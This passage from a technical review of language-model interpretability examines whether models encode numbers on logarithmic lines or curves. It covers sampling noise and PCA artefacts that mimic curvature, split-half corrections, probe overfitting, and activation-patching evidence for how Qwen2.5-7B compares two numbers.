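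They used two projections. PCA ignores the numbers' values, while partial least squares (PLS) chooses the direction whose projection has the greatest covariance with those values. The table gives β for each projection at the layer where it worked best.

| Model | β with PCA | β with PLS | Variance in first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 | 60% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 | 31% |
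| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 | 35% |

With PCA, β is near or below 1 in all six models. This supports logarithmic or stronger compression, except in Llama-3.1-8B, where the first component hardly kept the numbers in order. With PLS, β is higher in every model. AlQuabeh and colleagues attribute the difference to PLS fitting the direction to raw values, which distorts the spacing.

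But no projection can distort the relative spacing of points on a straight line. If the two values of β came from the same layer, their disagreement would be evidence that the groups of numbers lie along several directions, which PLS can weight differently. The evidence is weaker because the two values usually came from different layers, such as 3 and 7 in Mistral-7B, and the Mistral estimate for PLS has a standard deviation of 8.28. The low shares of variance in the last column don't show whether there are several directions, because they come from individual activations, which also vary with the examples in the prompt.

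Part of the compressed line could also represent length rather than magnitude. As a control, the researchers used random letter strings of increasing length. In Pythia-2.8B, the strings were almost as well ordered along the first component as the numbers, with nearly the same β (0.53 versus 0.54). The strings also formed an ordered, compressed sequence in Mistral-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, neither the strings nor the numbers were well ordered, and in the remaining models the strings were much less ordered than the numbers.

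A similar doubt applies to the accurate Mistral-7B probes for log magnitude in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*. A probe trained on ordinary decimals reached an R² of only 0.56 when tested on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation reached only 0.34 on decimals. A probe trained on both had an R² above 0.998. A common direction for the two notations therefore exists, but training on only one notation doesn't identify that direction.

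### The Weber's law study

In a study of Weber's law published in March 2026, Cacioli argues that both sides are right. Weber's law states that the smallest noticeable difference between two stimuli is proportional to their size, which would be expected if equal ratios were equally far apart on an internal scale. Cacioli looked for such a scale in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and later in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

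The stimuli were 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from a second to a year, and 14 distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. Each appeared in several carrier sentences, such as "The number 50 is a quantity". Averaging over the sentences gave one centroid per value, and the 26 numbers gave 325 pairs. For every pair, Cacioli measured the Euclidean distance and the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the centroids. Representational similarity analysis then compares these distances with the differences each hypothesis predicts, |z₁ − z₂| for a linear scale and |log z₁ − log z₂| for a logarithmic one. It uses rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances by size.

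The logarithmic scale fitted better than the linear one for all three kinds of magnitude, at all 16 upper layers in both main models. For numbers in Llama, the rank correlation at the best layers was 0.93 to 0.96 for the logarithmic scale and 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear scale. A regression of the cosine distances on the logarithmic differences had an R² of 0.83 to 0.88, compared with 0.14 to 0.32 for the linear differences. The logarithmic fit was weaker in Qwen.

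Cacioli also separated magnitude from digit count, which rises with magnitude. Log magnitude explained 55–63% of the variance in pairwise distances, and digit count explained 8–15%. Because these percentages describe variance in distances, they do not mean that 55–63% of the centroids' variance lies along one direction.

Cacioli proposes that the training data are enough to produce this scale. In 500,000 web documents, the frequency of a whole number n fell roughly as n^−0.77, and theories of efficient coding predict nearly logarithmic spacing for such a distribution. Cacioli notes that this evidence is correlational, since it doesn't include models trained on altered distributions.

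Cacioli argues that distances describe the global geometry, which is logarithmic, while probes measure whether values can be recovered. In this view, linear probes succeed because a smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches.

The two findings are compatible, but this explanation doesn't fit the experiment. Cacioli describes the earlier probes as favouring a linear target, but they all predicted log₂ z. Local straightness wouldn't have helped a probe for raw values either. If numbers of 2 to 10 digits, equally many of each length, lay on a logarithmic line, the best linear probe for z would have an R² of only 0.30. The simpler explanation is that both studies found evidence of a logarithmic scale, the earlier one in the readout and Cacioli's in the spacing.

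### What distances leave open

A path can agree closely with logarithmic distances and still be curved. We can compare three noise-free paths on which the values are evenly spaced in log z. Here Δ is the difference between two values' logarithms, scaled to suit each path.

- On a straight line, the distance between the two centroids is Δ.
- On a half circle of radius 1, with Δ as the angle, it is 2 sin(Δ/2).
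- On a staircase, each small rise in log z switches on one new unit and leaves the earlier ones on. Every step is at right angles to all the others, and the distance is proportional to √Δ.

All three distances increase with Δ, so all three paths have a rank correlation of exactly 1 with the logarithmic scale. Regressing distance on Δ hardly separates them either. For the staircase, distance is proportional to √Δ. If Δ is scaled to run from 0 to 1, two random values differ by Δ with probability density 2(1 − Δ), which gives Var(Δ) = 1/18, Var(√Δ) = 1/3 − (8/15)² = 0.0489 and Cov(Δ, √Δ) = 8/35 − 8/45 = 0.0508. R² is therefore 0.95.

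| Path | Rank correlation | R² of distances | Centroid variance in first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Half circle | 1 | 0.98 | 84% |
| Staircase with many steps | 1 | 0.95 | 61% |

These values are all higher than those for Llama, so the fits in the Weber's law study can't rule out any of the three shapes. The fits do support the claim that the numbers are in order and that two small numbers are further apart than two large numbers with the same difference. Cacioli acknowledges that the method can't distinguish a logarithm from other smooth compressions and doesn't show that the model encodes magnitude as a single logarithmic quantity. The study did require the first principal component to have a correlation above 0.80 with log magnitude, but the half circle also meets that requirement, with a correlation of 0.99.

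Ranking the Euclidean distances discards the information needed to tell whether the numbers lie on a straight line. On a straight line, the distance from 1 to 1,000 equals the distance from 1 to 30 plus the distance from 30 to 1,000. On the half circle and the staircase, 30 lies almost halfway along and the two segments meet at nearly a right angle, so the direct distance is only 71% of the sum. Noise in the centroids also lowers this ratio, so the test needs an estimate of the noise.

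*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) examines the points where numbers gain a digit. In six models, the centroids for numbers on opposite sides of the boundary between 9 and 10 were farther apart than the numbers' logarithms predict. Whether a pair crossed the boundary explained an additional 5–27% of the variance in distances. A control boundary at 15 had no such effect, while the digit boundary at 100 had a much larger effect.

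Extra distance between numbers can come from uneven spacing along a straight line. If the line has a gap of length s between 9 and 10, every pair that crosses the gap is further apart by s. If the path steps sideways by s instead, a pair that would have been Δ apart is now √(Δ² + s²) apart, so the increase shrinks as Δ grows. In five of the six models, a constant increase fitted better than one proportional to distance. A gap in a straight line would produce a constant increase, but the comparison didn't include a sideways step.

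The main direction of variation among neighbouring numbers turned by 82° to 90° at the boundary, which is more direct evidence of a bend. On a noise-free straight line, it wouldn't turn at all. But two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart, so noisy estimates from a few neighbouring centroids could produce the same angle. Repeating the measurement on separate sets of sentences would show whether the directions are stable.

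### Whether the models use the direction

If a model represents numbers on a logarithmic line, adding the same amount along that line should multiply every number by the same factor, because v·log z + δv = v·log(z·e^δ). Zhu and colleagues added the probe direction to Mistral-7B's activations over six consecutive layers while the model answered addition problems. At the most effective layers, the answer increased in 73% of cases. In one example, the model's answer to 2936 + 3519 rose from 6455 to 12515. They counted any larger answer as a success, so the result indicates that the direction has a causal influence on the answer but doesn't test whether it multiplies numbers by a constant factor.

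In another of their experiments, a probe could decode a value that the model did not use as a single number. Mistral-7B reads a number digit by digit, and a probe at the third digit of 5678 can recover 567. The researchers replaced the activation at that digit with the one from the third digit of 9999, where the corresponding value is 999. The model's answer to 5678 + 1234 changed from 6912 to 6932, as if only the 7 had become a 9.

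Cacioli tested a log-magnitude probe's direction on comparisons such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight". At layer 5 of Llama, adding this direction changed the probability of the answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times the effect of random directions. At layer 23, where the distances fit the logarithmic scale best, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random directions. In Mistral, the ratio fell less, from 2.9 to 2.3.

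The late result doesn't show that the model ignores the magnitude information. Many other directions would have fitted the probe's 26 values equally well, and the model might read several directions together. The effect also depends on the token. Zhu and colleagues found that in Mistral-7B, patching the number tokens mattered mostly before layer 14, while patching the last token mattered mostly after layer 20.

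The model's answers can also depend on something simpler than the decoded magnitude. Sasaki and colleagues predicted how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base's output favors one length over another. Across all comparisons, the difference between the lengths' logarithms explained 69% of the variance, while two binary cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82%. When the lengths differed by less than a factor of about 1.6, the logarithmic difference explained 2%, partly because it hardly varied, and the two cues still explained 76%.

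## Noise and smoothing that look like curvature

Sampling error, unlike uneven spacing, moves the centroids off their line. Each computed centroid is an average over a limited number of inputs. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the small errors in these averages can add up and bend the path between centroids sharply, even if the true centroids lie on a straight line.

### A noisy straight line in 4,096 dimensions

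Let the activation for the value z be

h = zv + ε, for z = 1, 2, ..., 100,

where v is a fixed direction of length 1 and ε is independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. The true centroids are one unit apart on a straight line. An experimenter records 100 activations for each value.

A readout along v returns z plus noise with a variance of 1. The values have a variance of 833.25, so

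R² = 833.25/834.25 ≈ 0.999.

A least-squares probe that has to learn all 4,096 weights from the 10,000 activations still reaches about 0.998 on new ones.

Averaging 100 activations cuts the noise variance in each dimension from 1 to 0.01. But 4,096 such errors add up to a squared distance of 40.96, so each estimated centroid lies about 6.4 units from its true position, while its true neighbours are only 1 unit away. The step from one estimated centroid to the next contains the errors of both, and its expected squared length is

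1 + 2 × 4,096/100 = 82.92.

Each step is therefore about 9.1 units long instead of 1. The 99 steps add up to about 902, while the distance between the two ends is √(99² + 81.92), or about 99.4. The estimated path is about nine times as long as its end-to-end distance, although the true ratio is 1. The same calculation applies to real activations, with the squared true spacing in place of the 1 and the noise variance summed over all dimensions in place of 4,096.

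The path also seems to turn sharply. Consecutive steps share a centroid, and the error in that centroid enters the two steps with opposite signs. The expected dot product of the two steps is 1 − 40.96 = −39.96, which gives a cosine of −0.48 and a turn of 119° at every centroid. The path through the triangular place code turned by 120° at every centre for much the same reason, because random errors in thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, as the units of a place code are.

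The ratio of path length to end-to-end distance depends on the size of the steps. If the analyst uses only every third, eleventh or thirty-third centroid, the true spacing between centroids grows while the noise stays the same. The table gives this ratio, with a noise-free half circle for comparison.

| Values per step | Noisy straight line | Half circle without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.07 | 1.57 |
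| 3 | 3.17 | 1.57 |
| 11 | 1.29 | 1.56 |
| 33 | 1.03 | 1.50 |

On a smooth curve, the measured length settles down as the steps get finer. On a noisy line, it keeps growing.

PCA is much less sensitive to this noise because long distances dominate the variance. The first component of the estimated centroids still explains 95% of the variance. The other 5% is spread across many components, so an analyst who wants to explain 99% needs about 70 more, all of which contain only noise.

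### Products between independent halves

The experimenter could reduce the bias by collecting more data, but would need about 400,000 activations per value to bring the measured length within 1% of the true length. Splitting the existing data in two removes the bias without new data.

Divide the 100 activations for each value at random into halves A and B, and compute every step twice, once from each half. Each estimate is v plus an error, and the errors of the two halves are independent and average zero. The expected dot product is therefore

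E[d_A · d_B] = v · v = 1,

which is the squared length of the true step. The ordinary estimate multiplies an error by itself, which always gives a positive number. Across halves, the product of two unrelated errors is as often negative as positive.

A single product is still noisy for steps of one value, with a standard deviation of 2.6, so some of the estimated squared lengths are negative. Averaging over all 99 steps gives a standard error of about 0.3. For steps of 11 values, a single product has a standard deviation of 4, which is small compared with the true squared length of 121.

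The same method measures turning, using the dot product of a step from half A and the next step from half B. On the straight line, this product also averages 1, and dividing it by the average squared length gives a cosine of 1, which means no turn. On a real bend, the cosine stays below 1 however much data there is. The previous section's comparison of the distance from 1 to 1,000 with the sum of the distances from 1 to 30 and from 30 to 1,000 also becomes reliable once each squared distance is computed as the dot product of the estimates from the two halves.

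In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) show how large the bias can be in estimates of the separation between two groups. They simulated 300 samples in 768 dimensions with no true difference between the groups, but the ordinary estimate put the groups 3.24 noise standard deviations apart. The calculation above predicts nearly this figure if each group has 150 samples, since √(768 × 2/150) = 3.2. Multiplying across halves reduced the estimate to 0.50.

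Dot products between the centroids of different values don't need the correction if the samples are independent, because the errors in the two centroids are then uncorrelated and don't bias the result. Noise does lengthen the centroid vectors, which shrinks every cosine similarity towards zero. It doesn't make similarity fall below zero and then rise again as the values get further apart, so this kind of sampling error can't explain the ringing in Claude 3.5 Haiku's representations of character counts.

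### How PCA produces sinusoids

Independent noise produces a jagged path, but PCA can also produce smooth waves from data that contain no oscillations. Shinn described this effect in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) summarises the possible causes as noise, smoothness along a continuum such as time, and small shifts between observations. Each component has its own frequency, and the slower waves explain more of the variance.

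*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derives the waves for a random walk, a path in which each step goes in a random direction. In a space with many more dimensions than steps, these directions are nearly perpendicular, so the walk is essentially the staircase from the previous section, in which each step switches on a new unit.

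After s steps of length 1, the dot product of the positions s and t is the number of steps they share, min(s, t). PCA looks for functions u(t) that this table of dot products only multiplies by a constant λ. Treat t as continuous, from 0 to n. Apart from the constant that centring removes, the condition is

∫ min(s, t) u(t) dt = λu(s).

Differentiating both sides twice with respect to s gives −u(s) = λu″(s), whose solutions are sinusoids. The slope has to be zero at both ends, which leaves

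u_k(t) = cos(πkt/n), with λ_k = n²/(π²k²), for k = 1, 2, 3, ...

The kth component's share of the variance is therefore 6/(π²k²), or 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked the waves against a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match.

When an analyst plots the second component against the first, the walk forms an arch. Write x = cos(πt/n) for the first coordinate. The second has half the amplitude and twice the frequency, so

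y = ½ cos(2πt/n) = x² − ½,

which is a parabola. Statisticians call this the horseshoe or arch effect. A reader who sees only the plot might conclude that the process went out and came back along a curve, when every step was random.

The first component alone predicts the step number with an R² of 96/π⁴, or about 0.986. The half circle has the same R², because half a cosine wave is the same function as the sine over a half circle. A random walk has no magnitude direction, but someone who looked at its first component and the R² would probably report one.

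Smoothness produces waves for the same reason as in the circle of 150 character counts. If the similarity between two centroids depends only on how far apart their values are, the principal components are waves, except for distortions near the ends. Park (2024) proves a related result in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*. In physical models whose statistics are the same at every lattice site, the variance of the components is related to the discrete Fourier transform of the data.

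Small shifts work through derivatives. If each observation is the same bump f(t), displaced by a small amount s, then

f(t − s) ≈ f(t) − s f′(t) + ½s² f″(t).

After PCA subtracts the average, the observations differ mainly along f′, which has one peak and one trough, and then along f″, which has one more peak or trough. These two directions look like the first in a series of waves of increasing frequency, although each observation contains a single bump. Place codes are prone to this pattern because neighbouring units often have the same tuning curve in slightly different positions.

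*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on Shinn's paper, points out that many different datasets can have similar principal components because they share the same slow variation. Methods designed to look for rotation have the same problem. The commentary cites a demonstration that jPCA, which neuroscientists use to find rotating activity, can report rotations that do not exist.

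### Noise without a curve and smooth codes with one

Sinusoids can thus appear whether or not there is a real curve. In the simulated straight line, the estimated centroids scatter independently, and the later components look random. If the analyst smooths the centroids by replacing each one with the average over 21 neighbouring values, the errors of neighbouring centroids become similar. The second component then becomes a smooth arch, and later components add more bends.

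This arch still does not reflect a curve in the activations. Its standard deviation is about 0.6 units, compared with 29 along the line, but it fills the plot if the software stretches both axes to the same size. If the analyst repeats the procedure on a second set of activations, the second component again looks like an arch, but it points in an unrelated direction of the 4,096-dimensional space.

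In a smooth code, by contrast, the curve is real, and more data makes it clearer. If the true centroids follow a staircase or overlapping bumps, their path bends, and the researcher is right to reject a straight line. The researcher can still learn little about the model from the sinusoidal shape, because a great many smooth codes share it. A cosine in the second component doesn't show that the network computes a cosine, let alone that it rotates anything. For Haiku, the evidence of rotation comes from the boundary heads' weights.

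A wave's frequency helps show whether smoothness alone could explain it. Over 100 numbers, the principal components of a random walk complete half a cycle, one cycle, one and a half, and so on. GPT-J's circles of periods 10, 5 and 2 complete 10, 20 and 50 cycles over the same range, and smoothness alone would not make such fast waves stand out. The circle of period 100 completes only one cycle, so it could reflect the slow variation found in almost any smooth code.

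Another test is to change the range of numbers. The period of the waves cos(πkt/n) is proportional to the number of values n, so using 50 numbers instead of 100 halves it, while a circle that tracks the last digit still repeats every ten numbers.

Kitouni and colleagues trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The learned vectors for these numbers formed a helix in the first three principal components. To check that the components were meaningful, they set all but the leading ones to zero, and the network kept most of its accuracy with relatively few of them. This shows that the network relies on the information in those components, but the leading components of any smooth code might pass the same test.

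Kitouni and colleagues also have two more specific pieces of evidence. First, their vectors for even and odd proton numbers separate. This alternation is the highest-frequency pattern possible over whole numbers, so a smooth code would suppress it. Second, when they lengthened the helix, the predicted binding energies shifted by a constant, and when they changed its radius, the curve of predictions changed shape.

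### False signs in the probe's errors

Some apparent signs of curvature come from how a probe deals with noise. Analysts often plot the residual, the true value minus the predicted one, and look for a pattern. For a least-squares probe, the residuals are uncorrelated with the predictions, so

Cov(ŷ, y) = Var(ŷ) = R² Var(y).

The average prediction rises by only R² for each unit of the true value, so the residuals plotted against the true value have a slope of 1 − R². If values from 0 to 100 lie on a perfectly straight line and R² is 0.69, the fitted trend in the predictions runs from 15.5 at a true value of 0 to 84.5 at a true value of 100. The probe is pulling uncertain predictions towards the mean, which looks like compression at both ends of the range. When the residuals are plotted against the predictions instead, the slope is zero.

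The effect is small for very accurate probes. On the half circle from the first section, the probe predicts 9.5 for a true value of 0. With an R² of 0.986, the slope accounts for only 0.7 of the 9.5. The rest arises because the position along the probe direction follows a sine, which changes unevenly as the true value increases.

Noise along the line that grows with the value causes a different problem. A linear probe pulls every reading towards the mean by the same factor. The best predictor hardly changes the small readings, which are precise, and pulls the noisier large ones back further, so its graph bends over at the top even though the centroids lie on a straight line.

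A non-linear probe can sometimes estimate a value z from the amount of noise alone. Suppose the noise in each of 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of cz, where c is a constant. The squared length of the noise is then close to 4,096c²z², with a relative error of √(2/4,096), or 2.2%. A non-linear probe that sums the squares of the coordinates at right angles to the line can therefore recover z to within about 1.1%. A linear probe can't use these coordinates, because the noise averages zero. If the readings along the line are poor, the non-linear probe will be much more accurate even though the values lie on a straight line.

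Galaxy images provide a real example of uneven noise. Lutterbach, Hoy and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature Mismatch and Local Errors in Galaxy Property Estimation*, fitted linear probes to the activations of five image models for 86,471 galaxies, then computed a local R² within groups of 2,048 similar galaxies. For three of four properties, local R² was lower in the groups with the faintest galaxies than in those with the brightest, by up to 0.22. Most of this drop came from noise in the catalogue's labels, not from the shape of the activations.

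### What flexible probes gain on new data

A flexible probe can also outscore a linear probe by fitting the noise in its training data. A probe that adds every square and pairwise product of 4,096 coordinates has 8.4 million extra weights, enough to fit 10,000 activations exactly, whatever their labels.

Even a linear probe can overfit badly. In their study of ordinal representations, Bassi and Tomar trained probes on 4,000 activations and tested them on 1,000. For the order of magnitude of numbers, the best layer of each model gave a test R² of 0.54 to 0.69, as reported in the first section, compared with more than 0.93 in training. In one analysis of Gemma-2-9B, the probe's R² was 0.99 in training and −2.92 in testing, far worse than always guessing the mean.

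The gap between training and test scores is less surprising given the number of weights. Gemma-2-9B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so a probe has almost as many weights as its 4,000 training examples. Least squares then divides the true error by about 4,000/(4,000 − 3,584) = 9.6 in training and multiplies it by the same factor on new data, assuming normally distributed activations and no penalty on large weights. A direction with a true R² of 0.6 would score 0.96 in training and −2.8 in testing. Bassi and Tomar did use a penalty, so the calculation shows only how such a gap can arise.

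Their other tasks show that a good held-out score and straight centroids don't always go together. All figures are ranges over the three models.

| Quantity | Test score | Centroid variance in first component |
|---|---|---|
| Column in a table | 98–99.6% accuracy | over 90% in the middle and later layers |
| Bracket depth | 53–57% accuracy | over 90% in the middle and later layers |
| Order of magnitude of a number | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 40–62% |

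For bracket depth, the classifiers were at least 99% accurate in training, while guessing among the eleven depths would give 9%. The researchers suspect that the classifiers learned which bracket characters tend to occur at which depth, a shortcut that failed on the test examples. The centroids still lie close to a line, so a gap between training and test scores is a fault of the probe and doesn't indicate a curve.

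The nine centroids for order of magnitude need four or five components to capture 90% of their variance, and Bassi and Tomar conclude that the representation has no coherent shape. But very large numbers are rare in web text, so some of the centroids are probably averages of few examples and have large errors. Splitting the examples in half and taking products between the two halves' centroids would show how much of the spread is sampling error.

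Non-linear probes often do worse than linear ones when data are scarce. Hai and Li trained both kinds to detect gender, race, religion and age markers in sentences, using six language models. They report the AUC on held-out sentences in 72 settings, each with 300 samples. The median result for a kernel probe was 0.068 below that of the linear probe, and for a small neural network it was 0.015 below. The kernel probe never beat the linear probe by more than 0.005, and the neural network did so four times. These are yes-or-no attributes, not quantities, but the drawback of extra flexibility applies to both.

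A non-linear probe can fail to outperform a linear one even when the representation is curved. Hai and Li also placed two groups on simulated spheres and added noise in every dimension. On the most curved spheres, the non-linear probes did no better than the linear one because the noise hid the curvature. Even a detector that was given the true sphere and measured distances along its surface scored 0.934, against 0.933 for the linear probe.

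Lutterbach and colleagues measured how much a linear probe loses by ignoring curvature. In each group of similar galaxies, they let the probe's weights change along the directions in which the surface of activations bends. They fitted this correction on half of each group and scored it on the other half. For one image model, the correction raised the local R² by 0.0059 to 0.0095, depending on the property. Curvature accounted for 0.0022 to 0.0039 of this gain, which is less than half.

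Lutterbach and colleagues fitted a quadratic function within each group to measure how each property curves across the activations. By multiplying estimates from independent halves of the data, they found that noise made up 45–66% of the squared size of the fitted curvature. Before they removed this noise, strong curvature seemed to go with low accuracy for both brightness and redshift. Afterwards, the link disappeared for brightness in all five image models. For redshift, it remained in three of the models with a strongly penalised probe and in at most two with a tuned probe.

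The surface can be noticeably curved even when the correction is small, because a linear probe on a curved surface already follows some of the bend. Removing that bend from the tuned probes' predictions made the fit worse in 93–100% of the groups. The size of the correction also depends on the data. On a set of 130,744 molecules, the part due to curvature was 0.020 to 0.029, several times larger than for the galaxies.

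### Checks against false curvature

The most direct check is to fit a straight line and a curve to centroids estimated from one half of the data, then compare how well each predicts the centroids from the other half. The line fit should allow any spacing between points, because otherwise logarithmic spacing along a straight line will count as curvature.

In the simulation, the line's predictions have an average squared error of about 84, nearly all of it from noise in half B. Predicting with half A's own centroids, which follow every apparent bend, gives an error of 164. On a half circle with the same variance along its first component, a line would have an error of about 241, and adding a second component would reduce it to 84. A Bayesian comparison of shapes, which a later section applies to two-digit arithmetic, also helps avoid mistaking noise for curvature, by penalizing extra flexibility.

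Shuffling the value labels, as in the control for GPT-J's helix, destroys all order among the values. A model that fits the real labels better than shuffled ones is therefore evidence of some order, but not of curvature, because a straight line would also pass this test. To test for curvature, the experimenter should keep each centroid's position along the fitted line and shuffle only the deviations perpendicular to that line among the values. If the deviations are independent noise of equal size, the shuffled paths will look as smooth as the original. On a real curve, neighbouring values have similar deviations, so shuffling them makes the path less smooth.

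When the noise is unequal or correlated, simulation is safer. The researcher generates activations along a straight line, matching the real data's spacing, number of samples and noise, including any growth of the noise with the value, and then runs them through the whole analysis, from smoothing to PCA. In the example above, the simulated path would be about nine times as long as its end-to-end distance, so a ratio of nine in the real data would not be evidence of a curve.

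The simulation has to include the whole analysis because the steps of the analysis can themselves produce false findings. Hai and Li ran their detection procedure on pure noise, with five random splits of the same data. When they treated the five results as independent, the test gave false positives in 22–37% of cases instead of the intended 5%. Searching many settings makes a false positive more likely, and so does picking the layer with the clearest curve. Before Hai and Li corrected their procedure, 83–95% of sets of 24 tests on pure noise contained at least one false positive.

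Repeat samples help only if they vary what the first samples held fixed. Suppose a prompt affects activations for the number 40 differently from those for 39 and 41. If both halves of the data include that prompt, the distortion is the same in both, and the product of their estimates still contains it. The halves should therefore use different prompts. A bend that appears under one set of wordings should reappear under another, in the same direction of activation space.

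## Number comparison in Qwen2.5-7B, where one direction carries the computation

Even a curve that passes these checks may have no effect on a particular computation. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 28 layers, decides which of two numbers is larger. The number activations form a curve when plotted, but moving an activation along one direction usually reverses the decision.

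### Patching one direction at a time

The prompt contains one worked example, the maximum of 12 and 4, followed by a line such as "The maximum of 99 and 61 is". The model answers correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers. It reads numbers digit by digit, so the researchers recorded each number's activation at its last digit, the first point at which the model has read the whole number.

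The geometric analysis uses 2,000 ordered pairs, which are 1,000 random pairs in both orders. The two numbers in each pair begin with different digits, as in about 90% of possible pairs, so the first digit of the answer shows which number the model gave.

The causal tests are interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. For example, the model runs on the prompt "12 and 61", where the correct answer is 61, but the experimenter replaces part of the activation for 12 with the same part of the activation for 99 from the prompt "99 and 61". If the model uses that part to determine how large the first number is, it now picks the first number as the larger one and answers 12. The answer is 12 rather than 99 because the patch changes which position holds the maximum, not the digits in the prompt.

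Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tests in which the model gives the answer the patch should produce. Hindupur and colleagues count a test as a success if the most likely next token is the first digit of that answer, here "1". They used 400 pairs of prompts for these tests and a separate 128 to find directions.

For a direction d of length 1, the patched activation is

h′ = h + [d · (h_source − h)] d.

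The patch changes only the coordinate along d. In the example, the patched activation has the coordinate of 99 along d and keeps those of 12 in the other 3,583 dimensions, so it may not lie near the number curve.

The study uses three directions: u for the first number at its own position, v₁ for the first number after the model copies it to the second number's position, and v₂ for the second number. The table gives the IIA for each direction and for the whole activation at the same places.

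| Part replaced | IIA, first number differs | IIA, second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| u, at the first number, layer 13 | 0.940 | – |
| Whole activation, same place | 0.072 | – |
| v₁, in one attention head's output, layer 14 | 0.460 | 0.000 |
| v₂, at the second number, layer 13 | 0.000 | 0.790 |
| Whole activation, same place | 0.000 | 0.980 |
| v₁ and v₂ as two separate patches | 0.675 | 0.885 |
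| Plane of v₁ and v₂, at the second number, layer 14 | 0.810 | 0.948 |
| Whole activation, same place | 0.825 | 0.985 |

The researchers found all three directions without using a probe. The direction v₂ is the first principal component of the activations at the second number. For u and v₁, where principal components had little causal effect, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it produces the intended answer.

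### Adding two numbers into a plane

A number's position along its direction is f(y), a function that rises almost steadily and roughly follows the logarithm. The numbers are unevenly spaced, as on the logarithmic lines above, but comparing them requires only their order, which any rising function preserves.

The model then has to move the first number to the second number's token, because each token's MLP receives only that token's activation. Head 14 of layer 14 does this by attending from the second number to the first, regardless of their values, and copying the first number. This head only moves a number, unlike the boundary heads that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which compare two quantities through attention itself.

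The copied number arrives on a new direction. The cosine between v₁ and v₂ is −0.08, so they are almost at right angles, while u and v₂ are more closely aligned. The residual stream adds the two contributions:

x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂).

If both numbers were encoded along the same direction, the activation would contain only the sum f₁(y₁) + f₂(y₂). If f₁ and f₂ were also the same function, the pairs (60, 10) and (10, 60) would give identical activations, which would not show which number came first. Two perpendicular directions give each number its own coordinate.

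The separate patches for v₁ and v₂ do nearly as well as a patch of the whole plane, which Hindupur and colleagues take as evidence that the two numbers combine additively. The gap is larger for the first number (0.675 against 0.810), probably in part because of where the patch acts. Moving the v₁ patch from the head's output to the residual stream raises its IIA from 0.460 to 0.710, perhaps because other heads also write along v₁.

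The researchers also set the two coordinates in the plane directly, using the average position of each chosen number on a nine-by-nine grid. The model's preference for the first or second number changed across a boundary roughly parallel to the one that separates y₁ > y₂ from y₁ < y₂. An experimenter can therefore predict the answer from the two coordinates.

### Local comparisons before a global one

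From this plane, one more linear step could finish the job. If v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular and have length 1, and both numbers use the same f, then

(v₁ − v₂) · x = f(y₁) − f(y₂),

which is positive exactly when the first number is larger. Qwen takes a longer route through the MLPs of layers 14 and 15.

Hindupur and colleagues ranked the 37,888 neurons in these two MLPs by their estimated effect on the answer. Twelve neurons, six in each layer, were among the top 20 both when the first number differed and when the second did. When the researchers patched the plane but held these twelve neurons at their unpatched values, the IIA fell considerably.

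Some neurons in layer 14 respond to a limited range of one number or to a combination, such as two numbers that are close together. Others compare the numbers, but only within part of the range. Neurons in layer 15 combine these outputs and respond positively when the second number is larger and negatively otherwise, across the whole range. They write to a direction that encodes which number is larger. A DAS direction trained at layer 15 on prompts with different first numbers had an IIA of 1.000 on such prompts and 0.655 when the second number differed.

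It may seem odd that neurons can pick out a range from a straight line, because a GPT-J neuron could not. A neuron in Qwen, like one in Llama, multiplies two weighted sums, and the first acts as a gate that is nearly closed when it is well below zero. Let p be the position on the line, and let the two sums be p − a and b − p, with a < b. The output is then close to

- 0 when p is well below a,
- (p − a)(b − p), a positive bump, when p is between a and b,
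- a negative number when p is above b.

Neurons that respond to ranges are therefore not evidence of a curve in this model. Gating can also restrict a comparison to part of the plane. If a neuron's two sums are p₁ + p₂ − c and p₂ − p₁, its output is near zero unless the two numbers are large together, and the sign of the output then indicates which number is larger.

The model takes in each number's magnitude along a separate direction, then divides the plane into regions before it produces an answer. So even here, the later computation is not a single linear readout.

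Much of the scheme carries over to three numbers. At the third number's position, three directions hold the three magnitudes, and neurons again compare them locally. The model also records at the second and third positions whether the current number is the largest so far. A head in layer 20 combines these records at the last token. The evidence is weaker than for two numbers because IIA gave too little signal, and the researchers instead measured how far a patch moved the relevant logits. They do not establish how the layer 20 head selects the right position.

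### A direction with more effect than the whole activation

In the first two rows of the table, IIA drops from 0.940 when only u is replaced at the first number's position to 0.072 when the other 3,583 dimensions are replaced too. If the model used only u at that position, replacing the other dimensions would make no difference, so something else in the activation must counteract u.

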